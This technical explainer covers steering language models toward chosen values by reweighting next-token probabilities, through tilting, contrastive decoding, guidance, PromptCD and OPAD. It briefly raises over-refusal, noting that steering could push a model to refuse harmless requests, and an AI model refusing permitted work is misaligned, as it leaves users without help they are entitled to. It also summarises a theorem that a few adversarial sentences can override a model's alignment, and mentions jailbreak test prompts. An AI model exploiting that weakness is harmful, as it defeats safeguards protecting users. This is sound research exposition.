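# Steering a language model toward chosen values by reweighting its next-token probabilities

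## What it means to treat a model's output as a mixture of values

Token reweighting steers a language model toward a chosen human value, such as security or self-direction, while the model generates text. It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities used to pick each next word. The method treats those probabilities as a blend. Some of the model's plausible output suits a person who values safety, some suits a person who values independence, and steering raises the share of one at the expense of the other. This description is trivially true in one sense, but it is doubtful in the sense that would matter most to someone trying to use the method.

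### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, write the standard form of the next step as

$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(U r)$$

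where $r$ is the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer and $U$ is a matrix that turns those numbers into logits. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With only three tokens in the vocabulary, logits of 0.49, 1.03 and 1.08 become probabilities of 0.22, 0.38 and 0.40. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e$, about 2.7.

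A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A special symbol marks the end. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) sets out this factorisation and notes that modern neural models output the next-symbol distribution directly. Token reweighting is possible because this gives a complete distribution at every step, which can be edited before the draw.

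The base distribution is the set of probabilities the model gives for the next token when nobody steers it. Operators already edit this distribution for reasons unrelated to values. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses typical sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At 0.7, the three probabilities above become roughly 0.18, 0.39 and 0.42, which shifts a little probability towards the more likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and drops the rest.

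### Human values

The word "value" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, a value function is a learned estimate of the score that a partly written answer will earn once it is finished. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) and *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) both use "value" in this sense. A human value is a broad aim, such as security or tradition, that guides what a person thinks is worth doing.

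The usual list of human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each.

| Value | Goal | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
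| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms | Conservation |
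| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values share motives, and values on opposite sides conflict: openness to change with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People do pursue opposed values, but Schwartz (2022) adds that they do so in different acts, at different times and in different settings. A language model's answer to one question is rather like a single act, so there is reason to expect problems when someone increases the weight on two opposed values at once.

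The number of values is partly a matter of choice. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19, with support from 15 samples in ten countries. By contrast, *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a working paper on the European Social Survey, describes analyses that could separate only four of the ten values (hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security) and merged the other six into three pairs. Other researchers blamed the choice of survey questions rather than the values themselves. Either way, there is no reason to expect a model's output to separate into exactly ten values.

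Models' internal states seem to partly reflect Schwartz's circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared methods of activation steering, which add a vector to a model's internal states. When a method's vectors fitted the circle better, steering toward one value more consistently raised accuracy on compatible values and suppressed opposing ones. If token reweighting behaves the same way, steering toward tradition will also increase conformity somewhat.

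Models also do not start out neutral. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on conversations that set self-direction against security and universalism against power. Without steering, all three leaned toward self-direction and universalism, although for two of them the lean toward universalism was small compared with the variation between scenarios. The study measured these leanings with a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies values from a model's internal states, so the results do not show how much token probability each value receives.

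### The mixture formula

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for what comes next and $v$ for a value. The mixture picture is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_v w(v)\, p(y \mid x, v)$$

The left side is the base distribution. Each $p(y \mid x, v)$ is a value-conditioned distribution, the probabilities that would hold if the text expressed value $v$. Its mixture weight is $w(v)$. The weights are positive and add up to one.

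Suppose somebody asks whether to leave the family business, and the model's answer so far is "You should". Three tokens can come next: "follow" (your own plans), "honour" (your parents' wishes) and "consider" (both sides). The self-direction distribution over them is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the tradition distribution is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). If self-direction has a weight of 0.3 and tradition 0.7, the base probability of "follow" is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.38 for "honour" and 0.40 for "consider".

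Now let the draw come out as "follow". That token is five times as likely under self-direction as under tradition, so it is evidence about which value the text expresses, and Bayes' rule gives the updated weight:

$$w(\text{self-direction} \mid \text{"follow"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.22} \approx 0.68$$

"Honour" would have cut self-direction's weight to 0.08. "Consider" would have left it at 0.30, since both values make that word equally likely. After the token actually chosen, self-direction already has most of the weight in the mixture that produces the next token. One more choice with the same five-to-one odds in its favour would raise its weight to 0.91, which is how early tokens commit the rest of an answer to one value.

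The formula with fixed weights can therefore describe whole answers, but describing single tokens requires weights that change with every token. If the example's probabilities hold for two choices in a row, the mixture gives two self-directed choices a probability of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.082. A procedure that reset the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 before each token would give 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.048. This procedure mixes values within one answer more often than the mixture does.

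The idea that a model's predictions average over something hidden predates its use for values. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed it to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In that paper, the model averages over hidden concepts that the sentences of a document might share, such as the usual order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, similarly write the next-token distribution as an average over hidden predictors that each new token reweights by Bayes' rule. Their version is exact only for an idealised model trained perfectly on sequences from a known process, which draws a task and then draws the sequence from that task. They cite synthetic problems, such as linear regression from examples, as settings where it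 is a good approximation, but a chat model answering questions about family businesses is far from both the idealised model and these synthetic problems.

### Two meanings of amplifying

"Amplifying" self-direction may mean raising its mixture weight. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.8 changes the example distribution to (0.42, 0.18, 0.40). A weighted average can never exceed the largest value being averaged, so no weight can raise the probability of "follow" above 0.5, its probability in the self-direction distribution.

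Tilting is a different operation, and it has no such ceiling:

$$p_g(y) \propto p(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p(y \mid x, v)}{p(y \mid x)} \right)^{g}$$

Here $g$ is the steering strength, and $\propto$ means the results must still be divided by their total. At $g = 0$ the formula returns the base distribution, and at $g = 1$ the value-conditioned one. At $g = 2$ it goes beyond the value-conditioned distribution, further away from the base.

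| Distribution | follow | honour | consider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weight of self-direction raised to 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, g = 1 (self-direction itself) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, g = 2 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets is the factor by which a token would multiply the value's weight. For "follow" it is 0.5/0.22, or about 2.27, which equals the exact updated weight divided by the original weight of 0.30. So tilting favours each token according to how strongly it would count as evidence for the value. "Consider" has a ratio of exactly 1 but still loses probability at $g = 2$, because "follow" takes up so much of the total. At $g = 3$ the probability of "follow" reaches 0.86, and it approaches 1 as $g$ rises further.

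A strength above 1 therefore deliberately exaggerates the value. If the value-conditioned distribution describes how a person who prized self-direction would plausibly answer, then at $g = 2$ the model is more one-sided than that person. An operator may want this, especially when the value-conditioned distribution expresses the value only weakly, but increasing self-direction then no longer brings the output closer to how self-directed people write.

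Other methods also multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor, but they compute that factor differently. Contrasting two prompts puts an opposing distribution in the denominator, and a value function replaces the ratio with an exponentiated score. Ordinary training on human feedback can also be read as one of these methods, because *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the training target as a base model conditioned on a model of human approval.

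Both operations need only the base distribution and one value-conditioned distribution. For example, raising the weight on self-direction from 0.3 to 0.8 is the same as averaging five parts of the self-direction distribution with two parts of the base, without using the tradition distribution. An operator can therefore compute either result whether or not the base really is a mixture of values. The mixture assumption is needed only to interpret 0.8 as self-direction's share of the result and the remainder as the model's other values, unchanged relative to one another.

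### How far the picture holds

Any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. The base in the example equals 0.3 of self-direction plus 0.7 of tradition. It also equals an even blend of (0.34, 0.26, 0.40) and (0.10, 0.50, 0.40), in which the self-directed half is much milder. A third way is 0.4 of a component that always produces "consider" plus 0.6 of one that never does, which separates hedging from committing and has nothing to do with either value. The base probabilities alone do not determine which split to use, so choosing the value-conditioned distribution also chooses the split.

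In practice, that distribution often comes from a prompt such as "answer as a person who values tradition". The prompt changes $x$, so the prompted distributions need not average to the base distribution. Suppose the tradition prompt gave (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the self-direction prompt gave (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) as before. Every blend of the two gives "follow" a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, but the base gives it 0.22, so no weights can reproduce the base. Anyone with access to the probabilities can check whether each token's base probability lies between its lowest and highest prompted probabilities. This is necessary for a mixture but not sufficient, because the same set of weights must fit every token.

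The nearest recent evidence concerns probabilities that models state in words. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records and asked, in separate calls, for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state (such as whether a news source was careful or careless), and the probability of the event given each state. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each state. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These gaps mostly varied from item to item instead of being consistently too high or too low, so a single correction would not remove them. None of the hidden states was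 a human value, and a model could pass this test even if its token distributions when prompted with different values did not average to its unprompted distribution.

If a model averages over hidden explanations by Bayes' rule, then letting it generate some missing data points for itself should leave its later predictions unchanged on average, because its own output contains no new information about the world. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using three synthetic problems with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The predictions stayed the same on average over short runs but drifted over longer ones. Those models are old now, but if the same drift affects values, the weights on those values after several paragraphs of an answer may differ from those given by Bayes' rule.

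### What Wolf and colleagues derive from a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the mixture to formal use. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, say politeness, and measure a model by the average score of the sentences it generates. Training text comes from many sources, polite and otherwise, so they write the unprompted model as a weighted sum with one distribution per source, and then pool the sources into two groups:

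$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Splitting the model's output distribution in two requires almost no assumptions. As they point out, any split will do, and one part will always score no better than the whole. The substantive assumptions are two further conditions. First, the bad part $P_-$ must score below some negative bound $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Second, $P_-$ must stay distinguishable from $P_+$. As text drawn from $P_-$ grows longer, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence must stay above a fixed number $\beta$ on average.

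The rest is the updating from the three-token example, with sentences in place of tokens. They are explicit that the mixture applies to whole sequences and that the weights of its parts depend heavily on context. Each sentence from $P_-$ multiplies the odds of the bad part by roughly $e^{\beta}$. Hence their main theorem: some prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

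in sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The weight $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, so rarity is poor protection. Take a bad part with a weight of about two in a billion ($\log 1/\alpha = 20$) and $\beta = 10$, both within the ranges they estimate for Llama models, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. The bound comes to 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

Nobody can extract the true parts of a model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to show the undesired behaviour. They drew longer and longer prompts from this stand-in and fed them to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's distribution converged on the stand-in's, with an estimated turning point at about three sentences, and its behaviour score fell sharply at a similar length. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the drop by about one sentence.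 This fits the theory, but a model that merely continued in the style of its prompt would also converge, even if it contained no fixed part with weight $\alpha$. The behaviours tested were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the experiment provides little evidence about Schwartz's values in particular.

A mixture weight that an operator sets to steer a model does not stay fixed. Raising the weight on self-direction from 0.3 to 0.8 at the start of a conversation changes only the starting odds, and a user can undo the change by writing several sentences that express traditional values. Tilting the probabilities at every token keeps steering the model toward the chosen value throughout the conversation. However, the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply to tilting, because the theorem covers models that generate from their own unaltered distribution.

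### Three places to steer

Liscio and colleagues sort the methods that need no retraining by where they act: on the prompt, on the activations or on the logits.

An instruction in the prompt changes $x$. In the mixture view, the instruction is evidence that shifts the weights, as any other text would, and whatever the user writes afterwards can counteract that shift.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal states while it runs. In the notation of Wolf and colleagues (2024), adding a vector $d$ to the last hidden layer changes the logits from $Ur$ to $Ur + Ud$, which multiplies the base probability of each token $y$ by $e^{(Ud)_y}$ before normalising. This is also a tilt, but its factors come from a direction inside the model rather than from a value-conditioned distribution. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform it, and its effect on the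 logits has no such simple form.

Token reweighting changes the next-token probabilities just before a token is sampled, without changing the model's internal states. It requires access to those probabilities and a value-conditioned distribution at every step, which usually means running a model a second time for each token. Someone using a service that returns only finished text can steer the model only through the prompt.

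## Isolating a value by contrasting two prompts

A single prompt that asks for a value such as independence gives a value-conditioned distribution, but its probabilities depend mostly on unrelated influences such as grammar, the topic of the question and the model's usual phrasing. These influences would be much the same under any prompt, so a second prompt, written against the value, gives a distribution that shares them. Dividing the first distribution by the second cancels the shared influences. The resulting ratio is roughly the factor by which the value changes each token's probability, and steering amplifies that factor.

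### The procedure

An operator who wants answers that favour self-direction would proceed as follows.

1. Write a positive prompt ("Answer as someone who thinks people should choose their own path") and a negative one ("Answer as someone who thinks people should follow their family's customs"). Add the user's question to both.
2. Run the model on both texts. This gives two next-token distributions, $p_+$ from the positive branch and $p_-$ from the negative branch.
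3. For each token, subtract a multiple of its log-probability in the negative branch from its log-probability in the positive branch.
4. Discard every token that the positive branch makes very unlikely. This rule is the plausibility mask.
5. Apply the softmax to the remaining scores and draw one token.
6. Append that token to both texts and return to step 2.

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, use this procedure with the score

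$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_+(y) - g \log p_-(y)$$

for every token whose probability $p_+(y)$ is at least $\lambda$ times that of the positive branch's most likely token. All other tokens score minus infinity. The steering strength $g$ is 0.5 in their main experiments, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Running both branches raised the time per token on three Llama models by a factor of 1.65 to 1.79.

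Step 6 keeps the branches synchronised. If each branch continued with its own token, the two would soon contain different sentences, and comparing their next tokens would be meaningless. But synchronising them means that the negative branch must continue a text it would rarely have produced. In the mixture picture, that text is evidence for the value. Suppose the negative prompt leaves self-direction a weight of 0.1, and each value-laden token is five times as likely under self-direction as under tradition. Two such tokens raise the weight to 0.74, so the two branches now largely agree and there is less difference to amplify. If models behave like this, the contrast has most of its effect early in an answer.

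The negative prompt also defines the target. Schwartz's circle of values puts self-direction opposite security, conformity and tradition, but contrasting self-direction with tradition will amplify different tokens than contrasting it with security. The subtraction amplifies any accidental difference between the prompts too, such as a more formal tone or a request for longer answers, so the two prompts should match in everything except the value.

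### From two models to two prompts

The subtraction was first used to improve the quality of generated prose. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) runs a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model on the same text, and scores each token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair. The plausibility mask also comes from this method, where the expert serves as the positive branch. Together, the mask and the subtraction select tokens that are plausible under the expert and least like the amateur's choices.

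Classifier-free guidance came from image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. They run one model twice, with and without the prompt, and compute

$$\log p_-(y) + \gamma \left( \log p_+(y) - \log p_-(y) \right)$$

When the negative branch is the unprompted model, this is the tilting formula from the previous section. Sanchez and colleagues also put a negative prompt in that branch. They gave a small chatbot, GPT4All-J, an edited instruction such as "write a sad response" as the positive prompt and its default instruction as the negative one. At $\gamma = 3$, human raters judged that the guided answer followed the edited instruction better 75% of the time, and guidance did not make answers less relevant to the user's question. In another model,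 Falcon-7B, guidance narrowed the choice of next token, lowering the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread, from 5.4 to 4.7.

Later work kept the single model and varied the prompts. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) uses guidance to control how strongly a system prompt affects the model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes ROSE, which contrasts hand-written "reverse" prompts to make models safer. The survey defines this whole family of methods by a weighted difference between two sets of logits. That definition covers two formulas that treat neutral tokens very differently.

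### Where the strength enters the formula

Consider a token with the same probability $p$ in both branches. It says nothing about the value, so steering should ideally leave it alone. Under PromptCD's score it gets

$$\log p - g \log p = (1-g) \log p$$

The method therefore raises each neutral token's probability to the power $1-g$ before normalising, which flattens the distribution over these tokens. At $g = 0.5$, a neutral token that was 100 times as likely as another is only 10 times as likely. At $g = 1$, all neutral tokens are equally likely, and above 1, the originally rarer ones become more likely than the others.

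Guidance adds the contrast to a complete log-probability. Starting from the positive branch, with strength $s$, the score is

$$\log p_+(y) + s \left( \log p_+(y) - \log p_-(y) \right)$$

For a neutral token, the bracket is zero and the score is $\log p$. Neutral tokens as a group may gain or lose probability, but their odds against one another stay the same at any strength.

The family-business example shows the difference. Suppose the positive prompt produces the self-direction distribution, the negative prompt produces the tradition distribution, and 0.01 of the probability of "consider" moves to a nonsensical token, "banana".

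| | follow | honour | consider | banana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive branch | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Negative branch | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Subtraction, g = 0.5, no mask | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Subtraction, g = 1, no mask | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Guidance, s = 1 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

Both formulas favour "follow". Subtraction also makes "banana" four times as likely at $g = 0.5$ and fourteen times as likely at $g = 1$, although neither prompt gave any reason to choose it.

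For $g$ below 1, dividing the subtraction score by $1-g$ gives the guidance score with $s = g/(1-g)$, so subtraction is guidance with the temperature raised to $1/(1-g)$. Both formulas rank the tokens in the same order, so they differ only when the program samples and produce the same text when it always takes the top token (greedy decoding).

This conversion lets readers compare settings across studies. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a harmful branch from a safe one. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPAD and derives a form of guidance with strength $1/\beta$.

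| Method | Negative branch | Setting | Equivalent s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Contrastive Decoding* | Smaller model | g = 1 | None (unbounded) |
| Sanchez and colleagues, chatbot test | Default instruction | γ = 3 (raters' favourite) | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful prompt | g = 0.5 | 1 |
| OPAD, general tasks | No principle | β = 1 | 1 |
| OPAD, personalised tasks | No principle | β = 2 | 0.5 |
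| PromptCD | Opposing prompt | g = 0.5 | 1 |

Three groups with different derivations thus arrived at the same ranking rule for their main experiments, $p_+^2/p_-$.

### Why subtraction needs the mask

A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given point. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.97 in both branches and 30,000 unsuitable ones share the other 0.03 equally, at one in a million each. At $g = 0.5$, the sensible token's weight before normalising is $\sqrt{0.97}$, or 0.98. Each unsuitable token's weight is only 0.001, but together they total 30, so sampling would pick the sensible token only about 3% of the time. The mask excludes the unsuitable tokens from the total.

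Greedy decoding avoids this problem because the sensible token still ranks first, but it can still pick a very unlikely token if the ratio between its probabilities in the two branches is extreme. For example, a token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the positive branch and $10^{-13}$ in the negative branch gets a weight of 3.2 at $g = 0.5$ and outranks the sensible token. Tiny probabilities are poorly determined, so such ratios can arise for no good reason. Guidance has the same weakness, since it ranks tokens in the same order. The formula of Zhao and colleagues has no mask, so their greedy search protects against flattening but not against extreme ratios.

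Bi and colleagues tested the mask by counting how often an answer contained either the response the model had learned in training or the one stated in a supplied passage. An answer with neither was probably irrelevant or gibberish.

| Model | Unsteered | PromptCD without the mask | PromptCD with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 30.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7% | 53.8% | 85.5% |
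| Mistral 7B | 92.4% | 49.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.8% | 62.4% | 89.8% |

Either problem could explain the drop. The mask also limits what steering can do, because it selects tokens using only the positive branch. If the positive prompt doesn't raise a token above the threshold, no steering strength can restore it.

### When the prompt moves the probabilities but not the answer

The argument for subtraction depends on cases where a prompt raises the probability of the right token without making it the most likely one. Bi and colleagues looked for such cases by giving Llama 2 7B false statements and asking questions that depended on them. For example, they stated that the official language of France is English and asked for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a Frenchman. The desired answer was "English". The target here is faithfulness to a supplied text, even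 a false one, rather than a human value.

Before the positive prompt, "French" had a logit of 19.266 and "English" 12.211. With the prompt and the false statement, "French" fell to 17.578 and "English" rose to 17.062. The prompt narrowed the gap from 7.055 to 0.516, but greedy decoding would still have chosen "French".

The earlier logits can serve as a stand-in for the negative branch. Since only differences between logits matter, "English" wins when

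$$(17.062 - 17.578) - g\,(12.211 - 19.266) > 0$$

that is, when $g$ exceeds 0.516/7.055, or about 0.073. Even weak steering would change this answer. The same calculation for the other two failures that Bi and colleagues list gives a less uniform picture.

| Learned answer / passage's answer | Gap before the prompt | Gap after the prompt | g needed | Odds of passage's answer to learned answer, after prompt |
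| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French / English | 7.055 | 0.516 | 0.073 | 0.60 |
| Spanish / Arabic | 2.003 | 1.294 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Europe / Australia | 13.657 | 4.636 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

At PromptCD's usual strength of 0.5, "Spanish" would still rank above "Arabic". The prompt had barely changed the gap between them, so there was little to amplify. "Australia" would overtake "Europe", but only if the mask kept it, and any $\lambda$ above 0.01 would exclude it. Subtraction helps most when the prompt has already changed the probabilities a lot.

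These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct PromptCD's output. A real negative branch would instruct the model to rely on its own knowledge, probably with the false statement still in the context. That could make "English" more likely in the negative branch than it was before the prompt, which would require a larger $g$.

### Faithfulness and honesty

Bi and colleagues tested PromptCD on four models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They label the targets helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but by "helpfulness" they mean answering from a supplied passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. They compared PromptCD with two prompts from earlier work, each designed to make a model follow the passage. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage with no special instruction, with the better of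 the two prompts, and with PromptCD.

| Model | Natural Questions | ConFiQA | CoConflictQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 / 74.6 / 76.0 | 69.7 / 88.6 / 90.4 | 62.1 / 67.3 / 70.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 / 74.4 / 72.7 | 54.2 / 91.2 / 90.9 | 68.5 / 76.2 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 / 73.4 / 86.2 | 64.7 / 83.2 / 84.6 | 67.1 / 70.5 / 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 / 82.6 / 90.4 | 43.8 / 90.0 / 91.8 | 75.8 / 76.2 / 77.6 |

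The paper reports average improvements of 63%, 59% and 11% on the three datasets over the model with no special instruction, but most of the improvement comes from prompting. Averaged over the twelve cells, the match rate is 59% with no instruction, 79% with the better prompt and 82% with PromptCD. A prompt alone beats PromptCD in two cells, both for Llama 3. The median gain over the better prompt is 1.8 points, though Mistral gains almost 13 points on Natural Questions.

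PromptCD did more to suppress answers from memory. For Llama 3 on Natural Questions, 6.6% of answers matched the model's training with PromptCD, compared with 21% with the stronger of the two prompts on that measure, even though a prompt had beaten PromptCD on matching the passage. This is the expected effect of subtracting a branch that relies on memory. The exception is Qwen on ConFiQA, where the rate was 29.5% with PromptCD and 15.4% with no instruction.

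None of this isolates the effect of the subtraction. The natural control is PromptCD's positive prompt at $g = 0$, but the strength test went no lower than 0.2. In that test, on Llama 2, average match rates were 77.3%, 78.9% and 70.5% at strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The better of the two prompts averaged 76.8% on the same model, so at 0.8 the method did worse than an ordinary instruction. In guidance terms, the three strengths correspond to $s$ = 0.25, 1 and 4, so the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is much larger than the step from 0.2 to 0.5.

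Bi and colleagues tested honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. PromptCD raised the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly from 33.7% to 42.6% for Llama 2, from 32.0% to 49.2% for Llama 3, from 48.6% to 50.8% for Mistral and from 46.9% to 55.0% for Qwen. It beat two methods that contrast or track the model's internal layers, as well as RECITE, which has the model recite relevant facts before it answers. Bi and colleagues did not include a baseline that simply told the model to be truthful.

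Adding PromptCD also improved two methods that update a model's facts through its prompt, MeLLo and IKE. On a set of multi-step questions with Llama 2 7B, MeLLo's score rose from 32.6% to 43.1%, while IKE's rose only from 20.7% to 22.4%.

### Safe and harmful distributions

Safety is the target closest to a human value in the PromptCD experiments. Bi and colleagues tested it on SafeEdit, which contains 1,350 test cases in nine categories of unsafe content. Each case includes a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. A trained classifier labeled each response as safe or unsafe.

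| Model | Unsteered | DINM (edits the model's weights) | PromptCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.2% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.6% | 26.7% | 76.0% |

The increases are large, but the comparison has no prompt-only baseline, so we don't know how much a plain instruction to refuse harmful requests would have achieved. Bi and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test, and subtracting a branch that complies with everything could well push a model toward refusing too much. Their fluency score, which is based on short word sequences, fell from 7.5 to 6.0 for Llama 3 and from 8.0 to 6.4 for Qwen, but rose slightly for Llama 2.

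The older study by Zhao and colleagues does include the missing baseline. They tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests and had ChatGPT judge the responses. With a hand-written safe prompt and ordinary decoding, 71.4% of responses were harmless. Subtracting a branch with a hand-written opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, which suggests that subtraction can add about 13 percentage points to the result of the prompt alone.

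The hand-written opposite prompt did no better than using no prompt in the negative branch, which gave 85.4%. The opposite prompt describes a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant", so the contrast amplified helpfulness along with safety, which may partly explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues' own method replaces both prompts with tuned "soft prompts", lists of numbers that take the place of word representations and need not be readable. One soft prompt encourages refusal of harmful requests and the other encourages compliance. They tuned these on 600 example responses, which took under three minutes per model, so the method is not strictly training-free. With this pair, the harmless rate reached 92.4%. Models with little safety training benefited most. Llama-2-uncensored rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna-13B rose only from 92.2% to 97.2%, a rate the hand-written pair also reached.

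When they swapped out one half of the pair at a time, they found that the positive half was essential. Subtracting the tuned harmful branch from an unprompted one left only 15% to 19% of Llama-2-uncensored's responses harmless on three of the test sets. Giving the unprompted branch an ordinary safe prompt raised this to between 82% and 87%. This fits the near misses above, because the positive branch must already give acceptable answers a fair amount of probability.

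Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects by giving three models 100 ordinary instructions and comparing their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was unchanged or slightly higher for two models and fell from 92% to 85% for the third. Widespread refusal is therefore unlikely, but the models could still refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

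### OPAD: following a stated principle

OPAD starts from a principle, which can be any instruction about how to answer. Its positive branch reads the principle and the question, and its negative branch reads only the question. Zhu and colleagues define a reward as the log of the ratio between the two branches' probabilities, and then look for the next-token distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{reward}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_+)$$

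The first term favours tokens that the principle makes more likely. The second, the KL divergence from the positive branch, penalises moving far from what the prompted model would say. If the reward covers only the current token, the solution is

$$q(y) \propto p_+(y) \left( \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is guidance with $s = 1/\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger steering.

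OPAD's actual reward adds the log-ratio from the previous step. As the formula is written, that term concerns a token the program has already chosen, so it is the same for every candidate. Normalising the probabilities cancels it, and it should have no effect. But Zhu and colleagues found that on Mistral the two-step reward beat plain prompting in 38.3% of comparisons, against 30.3% for the one-step reward. Either their program does something the formula does not describe, or the difference is noise.

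Their justification for the objective is also weaker than it looks. They argue that maximising the distance from the unprompted model can substitute for approaching the answers people prefer, provided that the unprompted model is far from those answers, the principle fits them well, and the unprompted model can produce everything the prompted one can. But a distribution can move away from the unprompted model without getting closer to the preferred answers, as their own tests show. On role-playing tasks, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% at $\beta = 2$, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% at $\beta = 0.5$, which is four times as strong.

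The tests used 400 examples per dataset, greedy decoding and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, OPAD won 35.8% of comparisons with plain prompting and lost 23.5% on Vicuna-7B. On Mistral 7B, it won 38.3% and lost 22.3%. The rest were ties. Both methods used the same positive prompt, so this comparison isolates the effect of the contrast. On Vicuna, OPAD won 25.3% and lost 36.3% of comparisons with a method that generates 16 answers and keeps the one that a trained reward model scores highest. OPAD took about twice as long per token as ordinary generation.

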